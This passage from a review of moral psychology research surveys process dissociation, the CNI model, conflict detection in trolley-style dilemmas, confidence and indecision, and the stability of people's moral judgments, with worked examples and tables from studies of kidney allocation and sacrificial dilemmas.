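|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Tom | 65% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.63 |

An ordinary set of sacrificial dilemmas contains only cases where rules and outcomes conflict, so Maria and Tom would get the same score. Process dissociation estimates the two pulls separately, and would give Maria a higher score than Tom on both.

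Measuring the two pulls separately does seem to reveal effects that are hard to see in yes-or-no answers. Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered *U* and left *D* unchanged, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. Conway's thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, includes these experiments and also reports that people who saw being moral as an important part of their identity had a higher *U* and a higher *D*. This link was hard to see in their yes-or-no answers, presumably because the two pulls offset each other. People with antisocial traits such as psychopathy approved of more harms because they had a lower *D*, not a higher *U*.

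Patil and colleagues used both ordinary dilemmas and process dissociation to study how reasoning ability and style relate to moral judgment. With ordinary dilemmas, they could not establish whether people who reason more give more consequentialist answers. With process dissociation, people who reasoned more had a higher *U*, but reasoning was unrelated to *D*. They caution that *U* and *D* describe response tendencies, and that several mental processes may contribute to each. A high *D* could reflect empathy with the victim, for instance, or a dislike of performing the harmful action.

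The numbers also depend on the assumption that the outcome gets the first chance to determine the answer. If the rule went first, Maria's *D* would be 0.60, her rejection rate in clashing cases, and her *U* would be (0.90 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.75. Tom's *D* would also be 0.60, and his *U* would be about 0.13. Maria would still respond more to outcomes than Tom does, but their pulls toward rules would be equal. The four rejection rates fit both orders equally well.

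Estimates for one person are also imprecise. Patil and colleagues used ten dilemmas of each kind. If Maria had accepted harm in one more of the agreeing cases, her *U* would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.20 and her *D* from 0.86 to 0.75.

### The CNI model

In both versions of a process-dissociation dilemma, rejecting the harm means doing nothing. Someone who dislikes intervening in anything would therefore get a high *D*, whatever they thought about moral rules. Gawronski and other researchers developed the CNI (consequences, norms and inaction) model in 2017 to deal with this problem.

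To use the model, researchers add dilemmas in which a norm requires the action instead of forbidding it. In one standard case, a surgeon considers killing a patient to give his organs to others. In the switched case, another surgeon is about to do this, and the participant can prevent it. Researchers also vary whether acting does more good than harm, which makes four kinds of dilemma. The model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability *C*. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. The last column of the table shows how often people would act if *C* were 0.30, *N* were 0.50 and *I* were 0.60.

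| The norm | Benefits of acting | Consequences favor | Norm favors | People act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | Greater than costs | Acting | Not acting | 44% |
| Forbids the action | Smaller than costs | Not acting | Not acting | 14% |
| Requires the action | Greater than costs | Acting | Acting | 79% |
| Requires the action | Smaller than costs | Not acting | Acting | 49% |

The top row is the ordinary sacrificial dilemma. People act in it when consequences determine their answer (0.30), or when neither consequences nor the norm determines it and they happen to act (0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.14). Subtracting the second row from the first gives *C*. Subtracting the second row from the fourth and dividing by 1 − *C* gives *N*, and *I* then follows from the second row. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers use a statistical procedure to find the values that come closest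 to reproducing all four rates.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, explain why they want all four kinds. If someone would redirect the trolley whether it saved five people or only one, calling the answer utilitarian is odd, because the number of lives made no difference. Someone who refuses to act both when a norm forbids the action and when a norm requires it may just be averse to acting.

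The model changed the interpretation of some earlier findings. In a discussion on Minds Online, a philosophy website, Gawronski said that people high in psychopathy were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and more willing to act regardless of either. Their answers to ordinary dilemmas had looked utilitarian. Gawronski conceded that the standard set had too few dilemmas to estimate the model's three numbers for an individual. Later researchers have made individual estimates using statistical models that estimate the individuals and the group together.

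### The dispute over norms and inaction

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a preference for inaction isn't an alternative to deontological thinking. Many deontological rules prohibit actions, and someone who consistently followed the rule "first, do no harm" would refuse to act in many cases. The CNI model would count this as a preference for inaction rather than sensitivity to norms.

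Baron and Goodwin also argue that switching action and inaction changes the strength of the norm. Most people think it much worse to kill a patient than to fail to stop another surgeon from killing one. Stopping a colleague also has its own consequences, since it may cause resentment, invite retaliation or undermine the hospital's lines of authority. The colleague may also know something the participant doesn't. Participants may also disagree with the researchers about what the norm is. In one dilemma, guerrillas are threatening to behead a journalist unless a ransom is paid. The researchers assumed that a norm requires approving the payment, but one could equally believe in a norm against paying ransoms. When Baron and Goodwin asked participants which response a rule favored, many gave answers that did not match the researchers' assumptions.

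Gawronski and colleagues accept that a general preference for inaction can be deontological and that some of their labels were misleading. They maintain that this preference differs from following norms, because a person who follows norms will act when a norm requires it. They answer the objection about participants' beliefs by saying that *N* describes only behavior, specifically how much answers differ between actions that cause harm and actions that prevent it. They regard the inequality between norms as a finding that the model captures through the difference between *N* and *I*. They also say that Baron and Goodwin's reanalyses of earlier data did not use the CNI model, and that the model gives consistent results when it is used.

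The reply about unequal norms is the weakest. Suppose people have no general preference for inaction (*I* = 0.50) and *C* is 0.30, but the norm against harming has a strength of 0.70 and the norm requiring intervention has a strength of 0.30. They will act in 40.5, 10.5, 75.5 and 45.5 percent of cases, in the order of the table above. The CNI model fits these rates perfectly with *C* = 0.30, *N* = 0.50 and *I* = 0.70, so a researcher using it would infer a marked preference for inaction in people who have none.

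In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) tested whether the two norms are equally strong. They let participants skip a dilemma, which provided enough extra data to estimate a separate *N* for each kind of norm and a separate *C* for each kind of dilemma. The estimates differed, and a model that allowed for this fit the answers much better than one that didn't. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also rewrote the switched cases so that participants no longer had to defy a colleague. In the new versions, an assistant had selected the harmful action, believing the participant wanted it, and the participant could reverse the choice.

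### Do people notice the conflict?

Even accurate values of *U* and *D* would not show that anyone felt torn. In process dissociation and the CNI model, the rule matters only when the outcome has not determined the answer, so the two pulls never act at the same time, as Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer point out. The models can therefore describe a person who sometimes follows outcomes and sometimes follows rules, but never feels conflicted.

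Researchers therefore need another way to find out whether people register both considerations. This matters most for people who give the deontological response. On a simple version of Greene's override account, they might go with their gut reaction and never seriously consider the five lives.

Bialek and De Neys tested this in the three studies of *Dual processes and moral conflict* by swapping the number of people killed with the number saved. In one of their four dilemmas, a tour guide is stuck in the mouth of a cave as the tide rises. Five people behind him will drown unless someone uses dynamite, which will kill the guide. In the swapped version, only the guide will drown unless someone uses the dynamite, which will kill the five. Anyone who opposes killing and ignores the numbers should reject using the dynamite in both versions and be equally sure of both answers.

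Each participant saw two dilemmas in the clashing version and two in the agreeing version. To find out whether noticing the conflict takes deliberate thought, Bialek and De Neys had participants memorize a pattern of dots between each story's background and its crucial details. Half the participants got five scattered dots, which are hard to remember, and half got four dots in a line. In the first study, participants said whether they would perform the action, and in the other two they said whether it was morally acceptable. They rated their confidence, or in the third study their difficulty and feeling of conflict, from 1 to 7. The last column compares clashing cases with agreeing ones among people who gave the deontological response.

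| | People analyzed | Yes, clashing cases | Yes, agreeing cases | Change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 191 | 80% | 12% | Confidence 0.66 lower |
| Study 2 | 141 | 66% | 13% | Confidence 0.64 lower |
| Study 3 | 151 | 71% | 15% | Difficulty 0.57 higher, conflict 0.62 higher |

People were less sure about refusing to kill one person to save five than about refusing to kill five to save one. The harder dot pattern did not reduce this difference in any of the three studies. When Bialek and De Neys combined the studies, the data were about 43 times more likely if load made no difference to this gap than if it did.

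The comparison is a good one because the two versions have nearly the same wording and people gave the same answer to both. (People who gave the consequentialist response were also less confident in clashing cases, but they answered yes to one version and no to the other.) The comparison shows that at least some people who give the deontological response take the numbers into account, but not necessarily all of them, since an average drop of two thirds of a point could come from a minority who felt very torn. In the first study, this comparison included only about 50 people, because most participants said yes.

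The conclusion that people notice the conflict intuitively is less secure. Participants had no deadline and typically spent around 15 seconds reading the second part of the story and answering, so they may have deliberated a little while remembering the dots. Remembering the harder pattern made consequentialist answers less common in the first study but not in the second or third, so it is unclear how much deliberation it prevented.

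Response times alone would not have revealed the effect in the 2017 studies. People who gave the deontological response took about as long when the rule and the outcome clashed as when they agreed. In a 2016 experiment, Bialek and De Neys had found that such people were slower when the two clashed, but timing in that experiment began after participants had read the whole story. The response times in the 2017 studies included the time spent reading the second part of the story, which may have obscured a difference.

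Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found a larger effect in an experiment with 1,013 people. After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how torn they felt between acting and not acting. Ratings were about two points higher in clashing cases. The gap may be larger partly because their agreeing cases were extremely one-sided, with benefits as trivial as avoiding mild discomfort.

They also proposed a model in which both pulls can act at once. In clashing cases, a person who detects the conflict either resolves it or skips the dilemma. The chance of resolving it in favor of consequences is *C*/(*C* + *N*), so the stronger pull usually wins. This model fit the answers better than the versions without a conflict stage. But its estimate of how often each person detected conflict correlated only weakly with how torn that person reported feeling (0.34 among participants encouraged to skip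 and 0.13 among those discouraged from skipping). The model may therefore describe a group reasonably well, but it does not reliably identify which individuals feel torn.

### Sorting dilemmas into high and low conflict

Many studies label dilemmas "high-conflict" or "low-conflict" beforehand instead of measuring conflict. Kahane observes that psychologists base these labels on how much their subjects disagree, but that is only one method. Patil and colleagues call any dilemma "high-conflict" if the rule and the outcome clash. In a study of time pressure, Suter and Hertwig called a dilemma high-conflict if someone uses their own muscles to inflict an intended harm, and low-conflict if the harm is a side effect.

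Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested whether these features predict which dilemmas people find hard to decide. They gave 20 dilemmas to 189 students and classified a dilemma as high-conflict if the students answered slowly and disagreed with each other. The features predicted poorly which dilemmas were high-conflict.

| Dilemma | Personal force | Harm intended | Yes | Mean decision time |
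|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Yes | Yes | 5% | 2.8 s |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 15% | 3.1 s |
| Crying Baby | Yes | Yes | 40% | 6.4 s |
| Modified Bomb | Yes | Yes | 85% | 4.7 s |
| Standard Trolley | No | No | 80% | 4.2 s |
| Cancer Toddler | No | No | 52% | 7.4 s |

The top four dilemmas share both features, yet approval ranges from 5 to 85 percent. Cancer Toddler has neither feature and was among the slowest and most divisive. In it, a runaway train will kill five railway workers unless the participant redirects it toward their own terminally ill child. The conflict presumably comes more from love for one's child than from a rule about using force, and neither *D* nor *N* was designed to measure that kind of conflict.

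Cummins and Cummins also gave some of the students less time to decide. These students had 200 milliseconds for each word of the question, or about 4.4 seconds on average, followed by a warning and two more seconds. They gave fewer consequentialist answers to the dilemmas that Cummins and Cummins had classified as high-conflict, and to those in which most people approve of the proposed action. The time limit had no significant effect on answers to dilemmas in which most people reject the action.

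Suter and Hertwig found that time pressure mattered only for intended harms that involve personal force. Cummins and Cummins found that it had a smaller effect on these harms, where approval fell from 43 to 36 percent, than on side effects without personal force, where approval fell from 54 to 39 percent. Students with unlimited time also decided faster about the intended harms with personal force (4.3 seconds against 6.2), though they should have taken longer if those dilemmas involved the most conflict.

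People in a hurry might say no to any proposal. To test this, Cummins and Cummins had another 65 students answer within six seconds and then again without a time limit. Half of them judged whether it was appropriate to take the action, and the other half judged whether it was appropriate to refuse to take it. Both groups gave more consequentialist answers the second time, but only to the high-conflict dilemmas, so a tendency to say no was not the whole explanation.

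This result fits the idea that people need time to resolve a conflict, but closeness predicts much the same pattern. In the Rasch model, lowering a person's tendency to approve by half a unit reduces approval from 50 to 38 percent for an evenly balanced dilemma, but only from 12 to 8 percent for one the person usually rejects. Time pressure could shift that tendency by the same small amount on every dilemma and still change answers most where people are divided. Choosing dilemmas that divide people therefore makes a large shift likely, whether or not anyone feels torn.

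### Two pulls and the right answer

Swapping the numbers while holding the rule fixed tests conflict better than any of these labels, because it can show that a person registers both considerations. Whether both deserve any weight is a moral question. Baron and Goodwin cite an earlier finding that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease it prevents. A utilitarian would call the pull against vaccinating a bias, while someone who believes it is worse to cause a death than to allow one might call it moral insight, even if they agreed on every measurement of how torn people are.

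A conflict between rules and outcomes doesn't mean that a moral question has no answer. The Stroop task also creates a conflict, by asking people to name the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The word pulls them toward "red", but the correct answer is "blue".

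## What do low confidence and indecision show?

The most direct way to learn whether someone finds a moral question hard is to ask them. Researchers ask how sure people are that their answer is right, how hard it was to decide, or whether they would rather not choose. The responses are often correlated. In one experiment, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had people rate how torn they felt and how confident they were after each dilemma. The two ratings correlated at −0.73, and the researchers averaged them into a single scale of conviction.

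But a correlation of that size leaves nearly half of the variation in one rating unexplained by the other. People can be sure of a choice and still find it hard, as in Chang's example of cutting off one's own arm to survive. Someone choosing between two kidney patients whose only difference is one drink a week may find it easy to say which has the better claim, but still prefer to toss a coin.

### Felt difficulty

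In *Valence of emotions and moral decision-making* (2013), Carmona-Perera, Martí-García and colleagues asked 95 adults to answer 32 dilemmas from Greene's set and rate how difficult each decision was from 1 to 10. The non-moral dilemmas were everyday choices, such as whether to travel by train or bus.

| | Dilemmas | Yes | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 16 | 29% | 4.69 |
| Impersonal | 8 | 89% | 3.48 |
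| Non-moral | 8 | 97% | 1.58 |

Carmona-Perera and colleagues suggest that personal dilemmas feel harder because they carry more emotional weight. They might also feel harder because the options are more closely matched. Opinion was more evenly divided on the personal dilemmas than on the impersonal ones, and least evenly divided on the non-moral ones. On average, people rated even the personal dilemmas below the middle of the difficulty scale, although the researchers had already removed moral dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees.

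Some well-known dilemmas hardly feel difficult. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) had participants rate 22 personal dilemmas from widely used sets on a scale from 0 to 7. Seven dilemmas had a median rating of 1 or less. The participants were 60 male offenders in German prisons and psychiatric institutions, half of whom scored high on psychopathy, so other people might find these seven dilemmas harder. The paper calls the remaining 15 "high-conflict", though a median of only 2 was enough to qualify.

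Decisions that feel harder may not always take longer. In Moore and colleagues' length-matched dilemmas, people answered the personal versions faster than the impersonal ones. But the evidence on felt difficulty comes from different studies, with different participants, texts and ways of timing, so this doesn't show that the same decisions felt hard and went quickly. Koop found that the personal dilemmas took longer in Greene's original set, from which Carmona-Perera and colleagues drew theirs. Bialek and De Neys provide better evidence that a decision can feel harder without taking longer, because the same people who found clashing cases harder to refuse took about as long over them as over the others, although reading time may have hidden a small difference.

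### Confidence as agreement among considerations

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposed an influential explanation of why people feel surer of some answers than others when a question has two possible answers. Someone asked about the death penalty might think of a murdered child, then of an innocent man on death row, then of the cost of prisons. Each thought favors one answer, and the person gives the answer that most of the thoughts favor. The more the thoughts agree, the surer the person feels. Koriat compares this to a statistician drawing a conclusion about a population from a small sample. In this model, confidence is an estimate of how likely the person would be to reach the same answer if a new set of thoughts came to mind.

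Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, simulated a simple version of the model. A person considers at most seven thoughts and stops early if three in a row agree. Confidence is

1 − √(*pq*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of thoughts that favor each answer. It equals 1 when all the thoughts agree and about 0.5 when they split four to three.

Suppose 70 percent of the thoughts a person might have about the death penalty favor it. The person will say yes about 86 percent of the time. The first three thoughts all agree, giving maximum confidence, in about 40 percent of the yes answers but only about 20 percent of the no answers. Saying no also takes longer, with an average of 5.5 thoughts instead of 4.7. So the model predicts that people will be slower and less confident when they depart from their own usual answer. If different people draw on roughly the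 same stock of thoughts, those who depart from the majority's answer should be slower and less confident too.

To test this, Koriat and Adiv asked 41 psychology students in Haifa whether they were for or against 50 controversial issues, such as the death penalty, legalized abortion and disarmament. The students answered the whole list seven times over two days and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The first two rows of the table cover only items on which a student sometimes changed their answer, and the last two cover the first round.

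| | Mean confidence | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Student's usual answer | 59.8 | 2.29 s |
| Student's less usual answer | 44.9 | 3.49 s |
| Majority's answer | 77.8 | 2.86 s |
| Minority's answer | 62.3 | 3.85 s |

Both predictions held. Average confidence in an item also rose with the share of students who agreed on it (correlation 0.79). The more conservative students showed the same majority effect as the more liberal ones. Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, found similar results when people judged statements such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society" six times each.

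A more familiar explanation is social pressure, since people may hesitate to express a view they know is unpopular. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) reply that the same pattern appears in tasks with no social relevance and in comparisons between a person's usual and unusual answers, which pressure to conform cannot easily explain.

The assumption that people draw from a shared set of considerations is less secure, and it is not very plausible for questions about personality, because people presumably consult different memories when they describe themselves. Yet *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that people who gave the more common self-description were again more confident.

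Closeness to indifference would produce this pattern even without any shared considerations. Suppose the strength of people's preference for "yes" is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84 percent of people then favor yes, with an average strength of 1.29, and the other 16 percent favor no, with an average strength of only 0.53. People in the minority are closer to indifference on average, so we would expect them to be slower and less sure.

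Koriat originally developed the model to explain a finding about factual questions. Confident answers tend to be correct when most people get the question right, but wrong when most people get it wrong. If most people in a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, the few who say Canberra will tend to be less sure. This pattern is hard to see in ordinary quizzes because the popular answer is usually right. As *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* explains, researchers in Koriat's laboratory therefore deliberately included plenty of questions that most people get wrong.

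If moral confidence works the same way, most free people in a slave-owning society may have felt sure that slavery was acceptable, and the few who disagreed may have felt less sure of their view. High average confidence in an answer would then mainly be evidence that the answer is popular. Anyone who thinks moral questions have right answers should therefore be wary of using confidence to find them, though Koriat and Adiv hold that social attitudes cannot be correct or incorrect.

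The Haifa students gave their opinions on broad issues, but two other papers come closer to studying decisions about particular cases. Schooler, Okhan and colleagues, in *Confidence in Moral Decision-Making*, studied choices in which people had to trade off moral values against their own interests. People were more confident when one option was worth much more to them than the other, as we would expect if close options are harder to choose between, but their confidence also depended on how blameworthy the choice was. Vega and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognition in moral decisions*, had people give a quick answer to a dilemma, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider it with more time. The rating predicted whether people would change their answer. So low confidence seems to carry some information about a moral judgment, at least about whether the person will stick to it.

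### Declining to choose

Most experiments make people answer however unsure they are. When people may decline, how often they do depends heavily on what the experimenter tells them. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer told one group that it was better to answer than to skip a dilemma, and that people skip at most 10 percent of the time when a typical scenario leaves them undecided. They told another group that it was better to skip than to answer mistakenly, and that people in the same position skip at least 25 percent of the time. When rule and outcome clashed, the first group skipped about 2 percent of dilemmas and the second about 13 percent, but the clash increased how torn people felt by about the same amount in both groups.

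The option to skip also changes the confidence ratings. In another experiment, with 605 people, those who could skip were surer of the answers they gave to clashing cases than those who had to answer them all. People probably skipped the cases they were least sure about, which would raise the average even if the option made nobody surer. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare confidence ratings from a survey that allows skipping with ratings from one that doesn't.

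McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, looked more closely at why people decline. They showed participants 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so 30 percent of the time. (Language models rarely take this option, as Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found.)

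Many of the people who flipped a coin between two patients appear to have had a leaning but preferred not to act on it. If they had no preference, they would have split evenly when made to choose, and each flip could be counted as half a vote for each patient. Counting this way gives the more popular patients 77 percent of the vote, but they got 83 percent in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the flips gives 89 percent, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues could reject both ways of counting. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time.

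For one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin instead did so. This pair is easy if judged by rater disagreement, yet most people would rather not decide it. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar result for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker if they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Perhaps they think the difference is too trivial to settle who gets a kidney. In that case they aren't unsure, and simply think a coin toss is the fairest answer. Others may want to avoid responsibility for the decision.

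McElfresh and colleagues then built mathematical models of several possible reasons for indecision. Each model assumes that a person assigns a value to each patient and has a threshold, λ, that determines when they will flip a coin. If people flip because the patients are too similar, a pair with values of 9 and 8 should produce as many flips as a pair with values of 2 and 1. People who flip because neither patient seems a good enough choice should do so only for the second pair, and people who flip because both patients have a strong claim should do so only for the first.

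To test the models, the researchers gave 132 new participants 40 random pairs each and left out the 26 who never flipped a coin. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The last column of the table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the answers the median participant chose in the test half. Giving the three options equal probability would score 0.33.

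| The person flips a coin when | Best model for | Probability given to actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| the two values are less than λ apart | 27% | 0.43 |
| both values are above λ | 21% | 0.44 |
| the two values are more than λ apart | 10% | 0.41 |
| both values are below λ | 8% | 0.41 |
| neither patient is better on every fact by at least λ | 0% | 0.39 |

For the remaining third of participants, the best model was one of three included for comparison, usually a neural network. The network had mostly memorized the answers it was fitted to, and typically did slightly worse than guessing on their other answers.

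Similarity was the best explanation for only about a quarter of people, though that was more than for any other reason. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are indecisive for different reasons, which seems plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The models scored almost the same on new answers, and with only 20 answers to fit, which model scored best for a given person could easily be due to chance. Oddly, a tenth of participants also appeared to flip coins when one patient was much better than the other. McElfresh and colleagues were surprised by this too, and had included a model of this behaviour only for completeness.

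The model in the last row is meant to capture conflict, in which each patient is better in some respects. Its failure counts against this particular rule more than against conflict as a cause of indecision. A person torn between a young patient and one with two children might not care that one of them drinks slightly more, but under the rule any such difference can prevent a decision. The result for options that aren't good enough may not apply to other dilemmas either. People may be more inclined to reject both options in a sacrificial dilemma, where either choice leaves somebody dead, than in a kidney case, where either choice saves somebody's life.

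### When confidence misleads

People can be confident about a hard question because they have missed what makes it hard, so using low confidence to identify hard cases can misclassify such a question as easy. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* found that people who get problems like this wrong are overconfident.

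People who got the tricky problems right were also very confident. In three of the four studies, they were surer of these answers than of their answers to straightforward problems. The suggested explanation is that they had noticed the tempting wrong answer and knew they had avoided it. Noticing a conflict therefore doesn't always lower confidence, though it did in Bialek and De Neys's moral dilemmas. The difference may be that people can check that five cents is right by adding up the prices, but have no similar way to check that they were right to set aside the rule against killing.

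Moral conviction, the sense that one's position is a matter of right and wrong, can also make a contested question seem easy. According to *Neuroscientists link low self-awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues* (Dolan, 2025), people with strong moral convictions about political issues decide about them more quickly. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao found that moral conviction had a significant effect on response time, while the difference in how much a person supported the two options did not. This does not fit well with the closeness account, which predicts that the difference in support should matter. A committed opponent and a committed supporter of abortion might therefore both answer at once and with complete confidence, and a researcher who looked only at response time and confidence would conclude that abortion is an easy question.

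Some people are also better than others at judging how far to trust their own judgment. Researchers test this by having people make simple visual judgments and checking whether they are more confident when they are right. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reviews evidence that people who do badly on these tests tend to be more dogmatic about social and political questions. Their confidence is probably a worse guide to how hard a question is than other people's.

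Finally, some people give high confidence ratings to everything. In Koriat and Adiv's experiment, the students' average confidence in one round correlated at 0.94 with their average in another, so a student who was surer than the others the first time was nearly always surer the next time. Koriat and Adiv corrected for this by rescaling the ratings so that every student had the same average and spread, and the majority effect remained.

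Rescaling doesn't help if personality affects which cases feel hard. Carmona-Perera and colleagues found that people who felt less in control of their emotions while looking at unpleasant pictures rated moral dilemmas as more difficult, though the correlations were modest (−0.26 for pictures of accidents and injuries, −0.29 for pictures of violence and poverty). Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people high in psychopathy find moral conflicts less unpleasant. If a sample contains many such people, dilemmas about killing may rank as easier than they would in other samples, even after rescaling. Researchers who want to know which cases most people find hard therefore need a representative sample of raters.

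## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out whether individuals in an evenly split population hold firm but opposite views or are torn. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. The share of people choosing each lottery hardly changed, but on 48 of the pairs, more than 30 percent of people switched. Switches in one direction roughly canceled out switches in the other, so people's preferences would have looked steady from the totals alone.

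### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six sacrificial dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. About a week after that, 241 of them answered a third time. Participants rated whether the character should make the sacrifice on a seven-point scale, with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognize. In the table, switching sides means going from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

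| The sacrifice | Correlation, first and second answers | Switched sides, first to second | Switched sides, second to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a shark toward one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 17% |
| Diverting poison gas toward one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 16% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 7% |
| Killing a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 6% |
| Cutting a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 16% | 15% |
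| Smothering one's own baby | 0.74 | 12% | 10% |

On the average dilemma, 14 percent of people switched sides between the first two sessions. The average switch covered 3.6 of a possible six points, so most switches were more than a small drift across the middle of the scale. They were also spread across many people. Between these two sessions, 46 percent of participants never switched sides, 33 percent switched on one dilemma, and only about 5 percent switched on three or more.

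Psychologists usually report this kind of stability as a correlation, which averaged 0.66. A correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, not how often they repeat an answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) illustrates the difference with 3,712 Americans who answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. The correlation was 0.47, and 41 percent changed their answer, choosing from the same four options. In the table above, people switched sides least often on the organ case, but its correlation was the second lowest, presumably because nearly everyone rejects the killing and there are few differences between people to preserve.

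Researchers design sacrificial dilemmas to be hard, but people's answers to them seem about as stable as their answers to other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found correlations between 0.44 and 0.82 for questionnaires about other moral matters, compared with 0.66 for the dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) also found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the items on two moral questionnaires, on three different measures. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes toward 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people held them on moral grounds, even after controlling for how certain or ambivalent people were.

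Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also considered whether ratings changed because people had become more confident by the second session. If so, ratings should have moved toward the ends of the scale, but among people who changed their rating and stayed on the same side, only 45 percent moved outward. Growing confidence also can't explain why anyone would switch sides.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

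Boerstler and colleagues repeated their kidney cases many more times. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. Study One described each patient with four facts and showed the repeated pairs once per session. Study Two used five facts and showed the repeated pairs twice per session, so anyone who finished saw each one 20 times. Many people dropped out. The researchers analyzed those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

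The repeated pairs in Study Two included the two choices described earlier, A or B and C or D.

| Pair in Study Two | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 99.2% | 99.0% | 7.5 s |
| Second agreed pair | 99.7% | 99.6% | 7.5 s |
| Third agreed pair | 99.5% | 99.4% | 7.8 s |
| C or D | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.6 s |
| Second disputed pair | 63.2% | 85.8% | 9.8 s |
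| Third disputed pair | 71.9% | 87.9% | 8.8 s |

Stability has to be high on the agreed pairs, because if 99 percent of all choices go to one patient, people can't depart from their usual answer more than about 1 percent of the time. The 86 percent stability for C and D is more informative, because an even split sets no such limit. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would average about 59 percent, so most participants did have a usual choice. The even split comes mainly from people who favor different patients, though some people also waver. Stability on the disputed pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

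Stability scores look higher than the figures in some other studies because they measure how often a person gave their own most frequent answer. Judging from the average and spread of the scores, two randomly chosen answers by the same person to C and D would differ about 20 percent of the time, which is as often as people switched sides on the least stable sacrificial dilemma. This rate isn't unusual for other kinds of difficult choices. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people choosing between risky options change their choice about 15 to 25 percent of the time.

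Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also weren't rushing when they departed from their usual choice. For C and D, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds when people kept to their usual choice. The gaps for the other disputed pairs were smaller (12.4 against 9.1 seconds, and 11.4 against 10.0). Koriat and Adiv found the same pattern in opinions on social issues, and sequential-sampling models predict it if people's strength of preference varies from moment to moment.

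The link between response time and stability is much weaker across people. In Study Two, participants who took longer over a disputed pair gave slightly less stable answers to it (a correlation of −0.16), and Study One found no significant link. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also found that less consistent people took longer, in non-moral choices. People who are slower and less consistent may be prone to second thoughts, or they may have no clear preference that extra time could help them find.

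Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people change their answers because they have too many facts to compare. That can't be why answers were less stable for C and D than for A and B, since both pairs differ on all five facts. In Study One, answers were more stable for pairs that differed on four facts than for pairs that differed on three. With so few repeated pairs, though, they could have missed a small effect.

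### Putting a number on a close call

The more promising explanation is closeness. To measure it, Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. A patient's score is the weighted total of their facts, and the two scores determine how likely the person is to choose each patient:

ln(P(C) / P(D)) = score(C) − score(D).

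This is the Rasch formula with the patients' scores in place of a person's ability and an item's difficulty. The estimated weights then give the difficulty of a pair:

difficulty = −|score(C) − score(D)|.

A difficulty of zero means that the scores are tied, and the number becomes more negative as one patient pulls ahead. (The minus sign comes from the later study by Keswani and colleagues. Boerstler and colleagues used the plain difference, so that higher numbers meant easier pairs.)

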